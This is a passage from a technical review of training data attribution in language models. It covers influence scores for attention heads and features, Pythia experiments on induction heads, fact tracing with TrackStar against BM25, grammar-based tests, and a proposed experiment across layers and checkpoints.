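In the first half of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training, many of the lowest-contributing texts were about science and computing. Later, these subjects became less common among the lowest contributors and more common among the highest, while literature moved into the lowest group. For example, a page of website markup ranked near the bottom at about step 4,000, and a conversational interview ranked near the top at about step 5,000. Around step 107,000, a technical passage on molecular simulation ranked near the top and a scene from a novel ranked near the bottom.

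The change among the lowest contributors appeared in every model size from 410 million parameters upwards, but in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, scientific and technical texts became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same stages more slowly and never reach the later ones, which is possible but untested. Among the highest contributors, only the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models showed similar shifts. Reruns with other starting parameters or data orders gave broadly the same results as the original models of the same size, apart from one run in which training had failed. The crossover is therefore fairly reliable for medium-sized and large Pythia models, but it doesn't hold at every size.

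TracIn-style scores did not consistently show this pattern. Nishida and colleagues compared the gradients of the same training texts with those of 1,000 new texts from each of four domains, including science and literature. Early in training, the highest-scoring texts came disproportionately from the same domain as the new texts, especially for science. This tendency weakened later. So early in training, scientific texts were among the most helpful for predicting other scientific texts, even though they contributed little to overall progress. The two results are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions about when the model "learns science".

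The shift between domains could also reflect difficulty. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the fifth of texts that were hardest to predict made up 20% of the total contribution early in training (after rescaling), about 25% in the middle, and roughly 20% at the end. Technical texts may be harder to predict on average, and Nishida and colleagues did not separate the effect of domain from that of difficulty. They also did not change the training data, so their results do not show that adding science texts late would produce a better model. Matlin and colleagues argue that such a claim needs separate evidence, because data that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and other data may become useful only then.

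A text's subject is weak evidence of the level of the features that a model learns from it. A model can learn low-level features from a chemistry paper, such as the word piece "-yl", as well as abstract ones, such as the general structure of an argument. It can learn from a novel which words follow "said" and how to keep track of who is speaking. The rise in scientific texts' influence after the middle of training is consistent with models learning abstract features late, but it is equally consistent with their learning rare technical terms and notation, which are mostly tied to particular tokens.

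## Tracing a single attention head or feature to its training data

Most of the influence scores described so far concern the loss on a query text, which reflects everything that helps the model predict that text. For example, a model can continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat" by copying the earlier sentence, or because it has learned that cats often sit. To trace the ability to copy, one can instead estimate how much a training text would strengthen the attention head that does the copying. This score replaces the query's loss with a measure of what the head does, and uses only the head's parameters.

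### Matching large updates to words

An early experiment from 2023 looked for such links without deciding in advance what any component did. Researchers trained small three-layer models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used plain gradient descent, so each step was the sum of separate updates, one for each training example. Recording all of these updates, about 292,000 for one model, took 882 gigabytes.

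At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest parameter changes. For each neuron (one unit inside an MLP), they collected the examples behind these changes and looked for words that were unusually common in those examples. They then removed the neuron and counted how often the model's top prediction changed.

One third-layer neuron received large updates from examples that contained "war". Removing it changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron, without it, or both. In the published examples, the model predicted "war" only after the removal, so the neuron may mainly have suppressed that word. For a neuron linked to sports, the corresponding figure for "season" was only 14%.

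The method worked much less well in the first layer:

| Neurons selected by their | Different words whose prediction changed, per neuron | Share of these words that the updates had pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| first-layer input weights | 179 | 1.7% |
| first-layer output weights | 261 | 2.3% |
| third-layer input weights | 192 | 3.5% |
| third-layer output weights | 35 | 13.7% |

The first-layer figures come from only three neurons. Of the 46 neurons examined, 23 had a recognisable link to particular words, and all 23 were in the third layer. First-layer neurons may still have a traceable origin even without such a link. Many later computations use their output, so removing one can change predictions that have little in common.

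The search was also limited to single words, so it could find only low-level features. The researchers chose their rule for picking words after several others had returned mostly very rare or very common words, which probably makes the successful cases look somewhat better than they are. They found nothing for attention heads. A head's function usually concerns a relation between tokens, which a list of frequent words can't show.

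### Scoring texts for one head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a known function instead. They locate a head that performs it and find the training steps during which the head forms. They then score every text from those steps by its influence on the head, and retrain the model with the highest-scoring texts removed or repeated.

If $f$ measures the head's function and $\theta_h$ stands for its parameters, the score of a text $z$ is

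$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_h} f\big)^{\top}\,\hat{H}_h^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}_z$$

This is an influence function with $f$ in place of the query loss. It has a minus sign because a helpful step raises $f$ but would lower a loss. The matrix $\hat{H}_h$ approximates the Hessian for the head's parameters, using the same technique as Grosse and colleagues.

For induction heads, the measure uses $M$ sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats:

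$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)}\cdot w_{y_t^{(m)}}$$

Here $r_t$ is what the head adds to the running vector at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and $w_{y_t}$ is that token's row in the output matrix. The sum is large if the head directly raises the score of the token it should copy. For previous-token heads, $f$ is the average attention to the preceding token in random sequences, and only the query and key weights count. Because the test sequences are random, a training text can't score highly just by sharing a topic with them.

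Measuring influence only on the head's own parameters leaves out indirect effects. An induction head needs a previous-token head below it, but a text that strengthened only the previous-token head would get no credit for the induction head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they decided against adding up influence along the whole circuit because that would no longer show which of the two heads a text had affected. The induction head also forms long before training reaches the minimum that influence functions assume, so the scores need a separate test, such as retraining.

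### Removing and repeating the highest-scoring texts

Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models and saved checkpoints much more often than the public releases do. These are the settings for induction heads:

| Model | Steps scored | Texts scored | Texts removed | Copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 900 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 at step 800 |
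| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 700 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 at step 600 |

In each model, they removed just under 10% of the scored texts by ignoring their gradients. In the 14M model, the induction score rose sharply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts a much earlier rise, but they trained no model with fewer than 50 million parameters.

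Removing the highest-scoring texts delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, while removing the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Adding copies of the highest-scoring texts made the heads form sooner than adding random texts did. The same was true of previous-token heads. Because the random controls received the same amount of training, this is strong evidence that the scores identify texts that matter for these heads.

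In the 70M and 160M models, adding copies lowered the induction score at first. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of faster formation, but the longer run they cite as support shows only small declines after the score peaked. The early drop might instead resemble the harm that Lee and colleagues found when they gave repeated patterns extra weight too soon.

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the texts had been removed, repeated or left unchanged. This is less surprising given that influence follows a power law, with the top 10% of texts accounting for up to half of the total positive influence. At that upper limit, an average text in the top 10% has about nine times the influence of an average text outside it, but removing the whole group still leaves half of the positive influence in place.

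In another test, Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts, and the induction score still kept rising. The remaining texts, about 51 per batch or 105,000 tokens, had the same mix of content as the full batch. So the model can learn to copy from far less data than it normally gets, but the test does not show that it could learn to copy without repetitive text.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came much closer to removing repetition itself. They worked with a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model that has no MLPs, and reweighted individual tokens instead of whole texts. They chose the tokens using susceptibilities, which are related to the Bayesian influence function. A susceptibility estimates how extra weight on one token would change how much a head's parameters can vary without raising the loss. One pattern in these values picked out tokens that complete a repeated pair.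 When these tokens had zero weight throughout training, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they had two or four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner and became stronger. Models typically had one induction head at the normal token weight and often had three at four times that weight.

These results are compatible. Induction heads depend on repetition but not on any particular small set of texts, because repetition is so common that removing a tenth of the texts leaves plenty of it.

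Chen and colleagues also replaced the high-scoring texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M model's training with high-scoring texts from earlier or later intervals. The replacements worked about as well as the originals and much better than random ones. They conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation and not because of special texts arriving at the right moment. But the model always trained on the replacements in the same 100 steps, so the test shows that repetitive texts are interchangeable within that window. It doesn't show that the model would learn equally well from them at any time.

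### Repetitive texts and a general copying rule

Many of the highest-scoring texts look like noise. One is a settings file for terminal colours that repeats the same XML tags and long strings of encoded data for each colour. Others contain LaTeX formulas, program code, rows of a database, or the string "Aczg" over and over. These texts strengthen a head that copies repeated sequences of any tokens, including random ones, though a reader who saw only the texts might conclude that they teach the model low-level features, such as which tag follows which.

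Experiments with artificial text support the idea that simple repetition can produce this general copying rule, even when the text has almost no abstract structure. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the token-pair frequencies of web pages, so it had no meaning beyond which token tends to follow which. They controlled how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When recurrences made up 10% of the text, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. If it followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however common the recurrences were. In another experiment, grouping tokens into classes that behave alike affected the outcome only near this threshold.

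Repetition alone doesn't explain the scores. As a control, Chen and colleagues added texts that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the high-scoring texts and were similar in source and predictability. These helped less than the high-scoring texts. Texts chosen with a version of $f$ that measured only the head's attention pattern also helped less. So the score seems to depend partly on whether a text rewards the head for actually writing the copied token.

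They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to turn the 2,000 texts that scored highest for the 14M model into templates and write programs that generate new text from them. Adding this artificial text to the training data raised the induction score at the end of the scored period in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14M model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the 160M model. Templates made from the 160M model's own highest-scoring texts raised its score only to 0.521. The structure of the texts seems to matter more than their subject, and structure that helps one model size also helps others.

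The level of the feature a model learns is therefore hard to judge from how the top-ranked texts look. Checking which components the texts affect is a better test. In the 14M model, three induction heads had many of their top texts in common, while three heads with other functions shared few of those texts. Texts chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others. The score therefore seems to track a function that several heads share.

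Following only one head in a larger model can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues changed the data for the 160M model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A researcher who measured only the weakened head would have overestimated how much the intervention harmed copying.

The evidence for larger models and other components is mostly descriptive. For induction heads in OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the top-scoring texts included alphabetical word lists ("embassy embattled embedded") and tables with one number per month. Chen and colleagues suggest that repetition becomes more abstract with scale, but they did not retrain these models. They also scored texts for features from a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, and the top texts for one feature were full of LaTeX formulas. Training on the formulas may have created the feature, or the formulas may only activate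 it.

Other work applies the idea to different targets. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) replaces the query text with a direction in the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder feature. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple, readable model of a language model's behaviour and traces changes in it to individual training examples.

### Copying and in-context learning

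Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce much of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative number means the model gains more from context. This gain shrank when removing texts weakened the induction heads, and grew when repeating texts strengthened them.

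A difference between two losses can also improve because the model gets worse at predicting early tokens. Similarly, when Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads other than induction heads, in-context learning often seemed to increase, apparently because context now helped with tokens that the model could no longer predict in other ways. Worse prediction of early tokens is probably not the main explanation for the effect of repeating texts, since the repetition did not noticeably change the models' overall loss on Wikipedia articles.

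A more serious limitation is that the loss-difference measure mostly reflects copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with no loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could predict. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at copying random sequences. By the loss-difference measure, its in-context learning appeared to get worse during training.

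But the model could still learn from examples when it could not copy the answer from the text, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Chen and colleagues' retraining results are therefore good evidence that induction heads help models reuse earlier text, but weak evidence that in-context learning in general depends on them.

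### Which predictions build a feature

A score for a whole text leaves open which predictions within the text build the component. The answer isn't always the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied why models represent properties at one token that only help with much later ones. They consider the activation at token $i$ in one layer, and split the gradient according to how it relates to that activation:

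- Direct learning comes from the error in predicting the token right after $i$, and reaches the parameters through the activation.
- Pre-caching also passes through the activation, but comes from errors at later tokens, whose attention heads use information from token $i$.
- Circuit sharing covers everything that bypasses the activation. It can still affect the feature because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position.

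Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at token $j$, and let $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the same loss when no gradient can pass through the chosen activation. Then

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla\big(L_i-L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla\big(L_j-L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

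To score how much each part contributes to a feature with direction $w$, they compare the feature's current value with its value in the finished model. If $x_\theta$ is the activation under the current parameters and $x_{\theta^*}$ is the activation under the final ones, the mismatch is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot x_\theta - w\cdot x_{\theta^*}\big)^2$$

For plain gradient descent, the score of a gradient part $G$ is $\nabla R\cdot G$, which is positive if a training step against $G$ would bring the feature closer to its final value. Adding up the scores over all steps gives the part's total contribution. This method requires two identical training runs, because the final model and the feature directions are not known during the first. For Adam, Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average of gradients for each part but divide all three by the same denominator, so the parts add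 up to the actual step.

This resembles the measure of progress that Nishida and colleagues use, but it follows one feature instead of the distance between all parameters. It relies on the feature's final direction, as a dictionary fitted only to the last checkpoint does, so a training step that only turns an existing feature towards that direction counts as building the feature.

Two toy tasks show why later predictions matter. In each, a two-layer model reads ten random tokens and then predicts ten more. In the simpler task, the last ten tokens are copies of the most frequent token so far. In the harder one, they are copies of the token that most often followed "A". This requires a circuit similar to induction, in which one layer detects that the preceding token was "A" and the next layer uses this information. Detecting "A" doesn't help predict any of the first ten tokens, since they are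 random.

Rofin and colleagues removed pre-caching by blocking gradients between positions. Models with this restriction still solved the simpler task but reached 76% accuracy on the harder one, compared with 99 to 100% for the others. If the same is true of real induction circuits, the gradient that builds a previous-token head comes partly from predictions much later in the text. But a previous-token head can also help predict the next token directly, so learning one from natural text may depend less on pre-caching than learning the harder task does.

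They next studied a transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. The model only has to predict legal moves, but its activations also represent the board. For each move, some occupied squares matter to which moves are legal next, and others do not. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total contribution:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
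|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The model learns squares that are irrelevant to the next move mostly through circuit sharing and less through pre-caching. These squares get no clear direct contribution, so the model represents them less accurately. The intervals come from a single training run, so they don't measure variation between runs.

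For natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on short children's stories, with ten random seeds. Models trained without pre-caching had a much higher loss (3.29 compared with 2.53) but represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well. In ordinary training, direct learning contributed far more to these grammatical features than pre-caching did. For a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is, pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the second and third layers but less in the first, and its contribution began only partway through training. This suggests that broader properties of a text depend more on later predictions, although one feature is not enough to establish a general rule.

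Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B they used only the finished model. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time at a single token, and measured how much the predictions changed:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{total change in later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

The change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the feature. Near the final parameters, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more likely to have a very high or very low $Q$. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had a $Q$ of about 13,700, while one for references to scripts in web pages had a $Q$ of 0.002. These values measure how the finished model uses its features, so a feature that now mostly affects later tokens may have formed because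 it helped predict the next one.

The split could also make attribution to training texts more precise. For a previous-token head, one could calculate Chen and colleagues' score using only the pre-cached part of each text's gradient. This would help distinguish texts where the head directly improved the next prediction from texts that built the head because later layers used it for copying.

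## Telling concept-level influence from shared words

Attribution at an early checkpoint often returns texts that share words with the query and little else. The model may still have been learning low-level features at that step, but there are other possible explanations. Common words may have such large gradients that they dominate the scores. The scores may also approximate influence poorly, which Nishida and colleagues found to be a bigger problem early in training. Or scores from the chosen layer may be higher for texts with shared words at every checkpoint, even before training, in which case the list is not evidence of when the model learned low-level features.

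### Word-matching baselines

To see what gradients add, researchers compare influence scores with search methods that don't use the model. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. TF-IDF multiplies a shared word's frequency in a text by its rarity in the collection. If $n_w$ of $N$ texts contain the word $w$, its rarity weight is $\log(N/n_w)$, so a word found in one text in a thousand gets about ten times the weight of a word found in half of them.

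BM25, the usual baseline, also limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for length:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,z)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\;\frac{f_{w}}{f_{w}+k\,\big(1-b+b\,|z|/\bar{L}\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is a rarity weight like the one above, $f_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in text $z$, $|z|$ is the text's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. With the typical settings $k=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, the fraction for a text of average length is 0.45 for one occurrence and 0.89 for ten, so ten occurrences count about twice as much as one.

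If an influence method returns much the same texts as BM25, the gradients have added little. But returning different texts isn't evidence that the gradients captured a concept, because random scores would also select different texts from BM25.

### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

Fact tracing is the search for the training texts behind a model's factual answers. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues attempted it for a whole pretraining corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. Their 5,415 queries had the form "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

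Their method, TrackStar, uses the gradients of all parameters except the token embeddings:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g_z}{\sqrt{v}},\qquad \mathcal{I}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\|G(z)\|\,\|G(q)\|}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the same kind of correction as for Adam, where $v$ is again the running average of squared gradients. The random matrix $P$ compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the Hessian and weakens about 1,000 directions that most queries share, so that a text does not score highly just for resembling the question template. The last division removes the effect of gradient length.

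Chang and colleagues judged the results in two ways. They checked whether the top-ranked texts stated the fact, using the mean reciprocal rank: a query scores 1 if the first text states the fact, 0.5 if the second is the first to do so, and so on. They also took the final checkpoint, trained it for one step on a single retrieved text, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

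| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a text stating the fact in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings from a separate model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar retrieved had over 2.5 times as much effect on the prediction. In a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

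The first measure favours word matching, since a sentence that states a fact usually names both of the things it relates. The second favours gradient scores because it is very close to what they approximate, the effect of one training step from one checkpoint. The results are good evidence that stating a fact and influencing its prediction are different properties, but they do not show that TrackStar found the texts the model originally learned the fact from.

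It is often unclear whether the top-ranked texts match a query through a concept or only through shared words. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top texts were about other people called Alemayehu. The name is a shared word, but the model may have learned a real association between Ethiopian names and Addis Ababa. For "Disneyland is named after", the top text explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This text may match the query through the relation between a place and its namesake, or only through the words "is named after".

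TrackStar was better at finding texts that state the fact when the model was larger or the checkpoint was later. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on such texts. The trend fits the idea that early attributions depend on less specific features, but noisier scores at early checkpoints would also produce it. The comparison also combines all layers, so it can't show in which layers the change happens.

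### Fewer shared words

BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query, has an advantage in fact tracing that has little to do with influence. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this advantage by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google. BM25 then ranked only 24 to 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, depending on the model, while gradient cosine similarity ranked 49 to 63% there. So gradients contain information beyond shared words. But for the two Llama models, comparing only activations worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of this information comes from activation similarity.

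The advantage did not carry over to choosing pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues selected texts for further training of a 1-billion-parameter model at steps 10,000 and 30,000. At step 10,000, average test accuracy was 47.56% with gradient similarity, 47.49% with BM25, and 46.73% with random selection. At step 30,000, it was 50.26% with both gradient similarity and BM25, and 49.83% with random selection.

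Shared style can distort attribution scores, just as shared words can. When Jiao and colleagues used attribution to find unsafe training texts, every gradient method did worse once the data included safe refusals written in a similar style. Paraphrases used to test concept-level influence should therefore differ from the query in both style and wording.

Cosine similarity divides by gradient length, which stops long texts from dominating the ranking. This is probably why it did so much better than the plain dot product for Chang and colleagues. But a very short text can then get a high score from a single name. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top ten texts for factual queries were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Two thirds of the top texts contained only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% contained both.

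### Grammar as a test case

Facts are a poor test of concept-level learning because they are tied to particular names, whereas a grammatical rule applies across many different words. *Under the Influence* studied four grammatical patterns in GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. It ranked texts by how much more each influenced a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") than an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"). For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten texts contained the target pattern, but for reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexives every time, since the word itself identifies them.

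Most of the successful matches also used the same key word as the query. For words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative context, about 30% of the matching texts used a different word of this kind. For reflexives, under 3% on average used a different reflexive. Perhaps these small models learn such rules mostly word by word. But the ranking method may also encourage word matches, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the key word.

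In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for influence through structure. They trained 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. This lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. The influential sentences were mostly specific to their phenomenon, as removing those for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

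Shared words do not seem to explain the result. The influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries as the random ones were, as measured by BM25, but they met the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For a query about "this sketch", for example, one influential sentence contained "those products", which has the same structure but different words.

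BM25 gives very common words little weight, however, so some of the structural similarity could still come from function words such as "that". The largest drops also tended to occur for phenomena the models had barely learned, where a few sentences may be enough to change the outcome. Still, this is the best evidence here that influence scores can find texts that matter for a general pattern but don't share the query's vocabulary.

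### How far to trust the scores

Other results are much less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on data that included a few harmful examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to them. When 8% of the data was harmful, influence methods ranked a harmful example highest in at most 7% of cases for Llama and 21% for Mistral. Comparing activations did so in at least 96% of cases. Models fine-tuned on the harmless texts alone stayed safe, so the harmful examples must have caused the harmful answers, and the influence methods failed to identify them.

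Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Vitel and Chhabra reply that these experiments used default settings, which average over all layers, and that choosing layers and combining their scores differently can improve results. They showed this on other tasks, so it is unclear how much it would have helped here. The tested methods also did not correct for gradient length, which made a large difference in Chang and colleagues' experiments. That correction is probably not enough by itself, because activation similarity still beat gradient cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, when Jiao and colleagues searched for unsafe texts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

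The retraining results of Dai and colleagues show that influence functions can work on language models, at least for large groups of sentences in a small model. Scores for single texts are less reliable. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a text can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next, and proposes a statistical test of influence that allows for this randomness.

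*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods across 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. For random pairs of training texts, Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which text another method ranked higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

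So gradient scores capture more than shared words. In the examples that Schoenegger and Roth inspected, BM25 often picked texts that repeated the same prompt template, while gradients often grouped texts with similar structure and few shared keywords. But low agreement between the two methods doesn't show which is right, and the models were fine-tuned on repetitive templates that are unusual in pretraining data.

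BM25 also largely ignores very common words, so it can't reveal their effect. Matlin and colleagues (November 2026) describe a case in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic outputs of a Pythia-160M model to its training data. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless text scored highly alongside toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. Penalising the tokens in these clusters, about 2% of the total, during pretraining made the model 4 to 10 times less toxic.

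Matlin and colleagues conclude that a readable description of the top texts is only a hypothesis. Shared words, sentence structure or a common source could each produce the same scores, and telling these causes apart requires controls.

### A proposed test across layers and checkpoints

The pretraining studies discussed so far vary either the layer or the checkpoint when they score training texts. Grosse and colleagues compared layers at the last checkpoint, including for the query about inflation, while Nishida and colleagues compared checkpoints using all layers together. The following test, which is a proposal and not a published experiment, would vary both.

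For each query, one would write four short training texts that separate shared words from a shared topic. For the query "The river burst its banks after heavy rain", they could be:

| Training text | Shares words | Shares the topic |
|---|---|---|
| "The stream burst its banks after heavy snow." | yes | yes |
| "Days of downpour made a creek overflow." | no | yes |
| "Regulators fined the banks after heavy losses." | yes | no |
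| "Two editors chose this photo for April." | no | no |

The texts should have similar lengths, and the check for shared words should use the model's tokens and include function words. "Rain" and "downpour" may be linked only because they appear in similar contexts, so a second set of queries could use grammatical patterns.

At each layer and checkpoint, the score is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training text and the query text in that layer. The concept effect is the average score of the topic-only texts minus the average score of the unrelated texts. The word effect is calculated the same way, with the words-only texts in place of the topic-only texts. The unnormalised scores are also worth keeping, since comparing the two rankings shows whether large gradients alone change the order.

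An untrained model is an essential control, because texts with the same words can have similar gradients even when the embeddings are random. This similarity could be measured on Pythia's step 0 checkpoint, and the PolyPythias would show how much it varies between random initializations. A concept effect at step 0 would mean that the texts still differ in some way other than topic.

Retraining would show whether the scores predict real effects. Starting from one checkpoint, one could train several copies for about 100 steps on the same ordinary batches, adding a different type of text for each copy. One could then measure the loss on new texts that are about the topic but share no words with the added texts, to see whether the model had learned something general. To test one layer's scores, the added texts should change only that layer's parameters. One would have to repeat the experiment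 several times because of the randomness that Panda and colleagues describe.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The word effect is as large at step 0 as later, and there is no concept effect | The layer favours shared words regardless of training |
| The word effect grows above its step-0 level first and the concept effect appears later, with retraining in agreement | The model learns low-level links before concept-level ones |
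| The concept effect appears at different steps in different layers | The best checkpoint for tracing a concept depends on the layer |
| Words-only texts lead the ranking only in the unnormalised scores | Large gradients explain the early word matches |
| Topic-only texts help in retraining but have low scores | The scores are a poor approximation at that checkpoint |

Recording activation similarity and error similarity separately would also help, because a concept effect in a lower layer could come from the error signal.

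Scoring would take little compute for a small model. One backward pass through Pythia-160M gives the gradients for all 12 layers, so 300 queries with four texts each would need 1,500 passes per checkpoint, or 30,000 for 20 checkpoints. Retraining would take far more compute, so it makes sense to limit it to a few layers and checkpoints where the competing explanations predict clearly different results.
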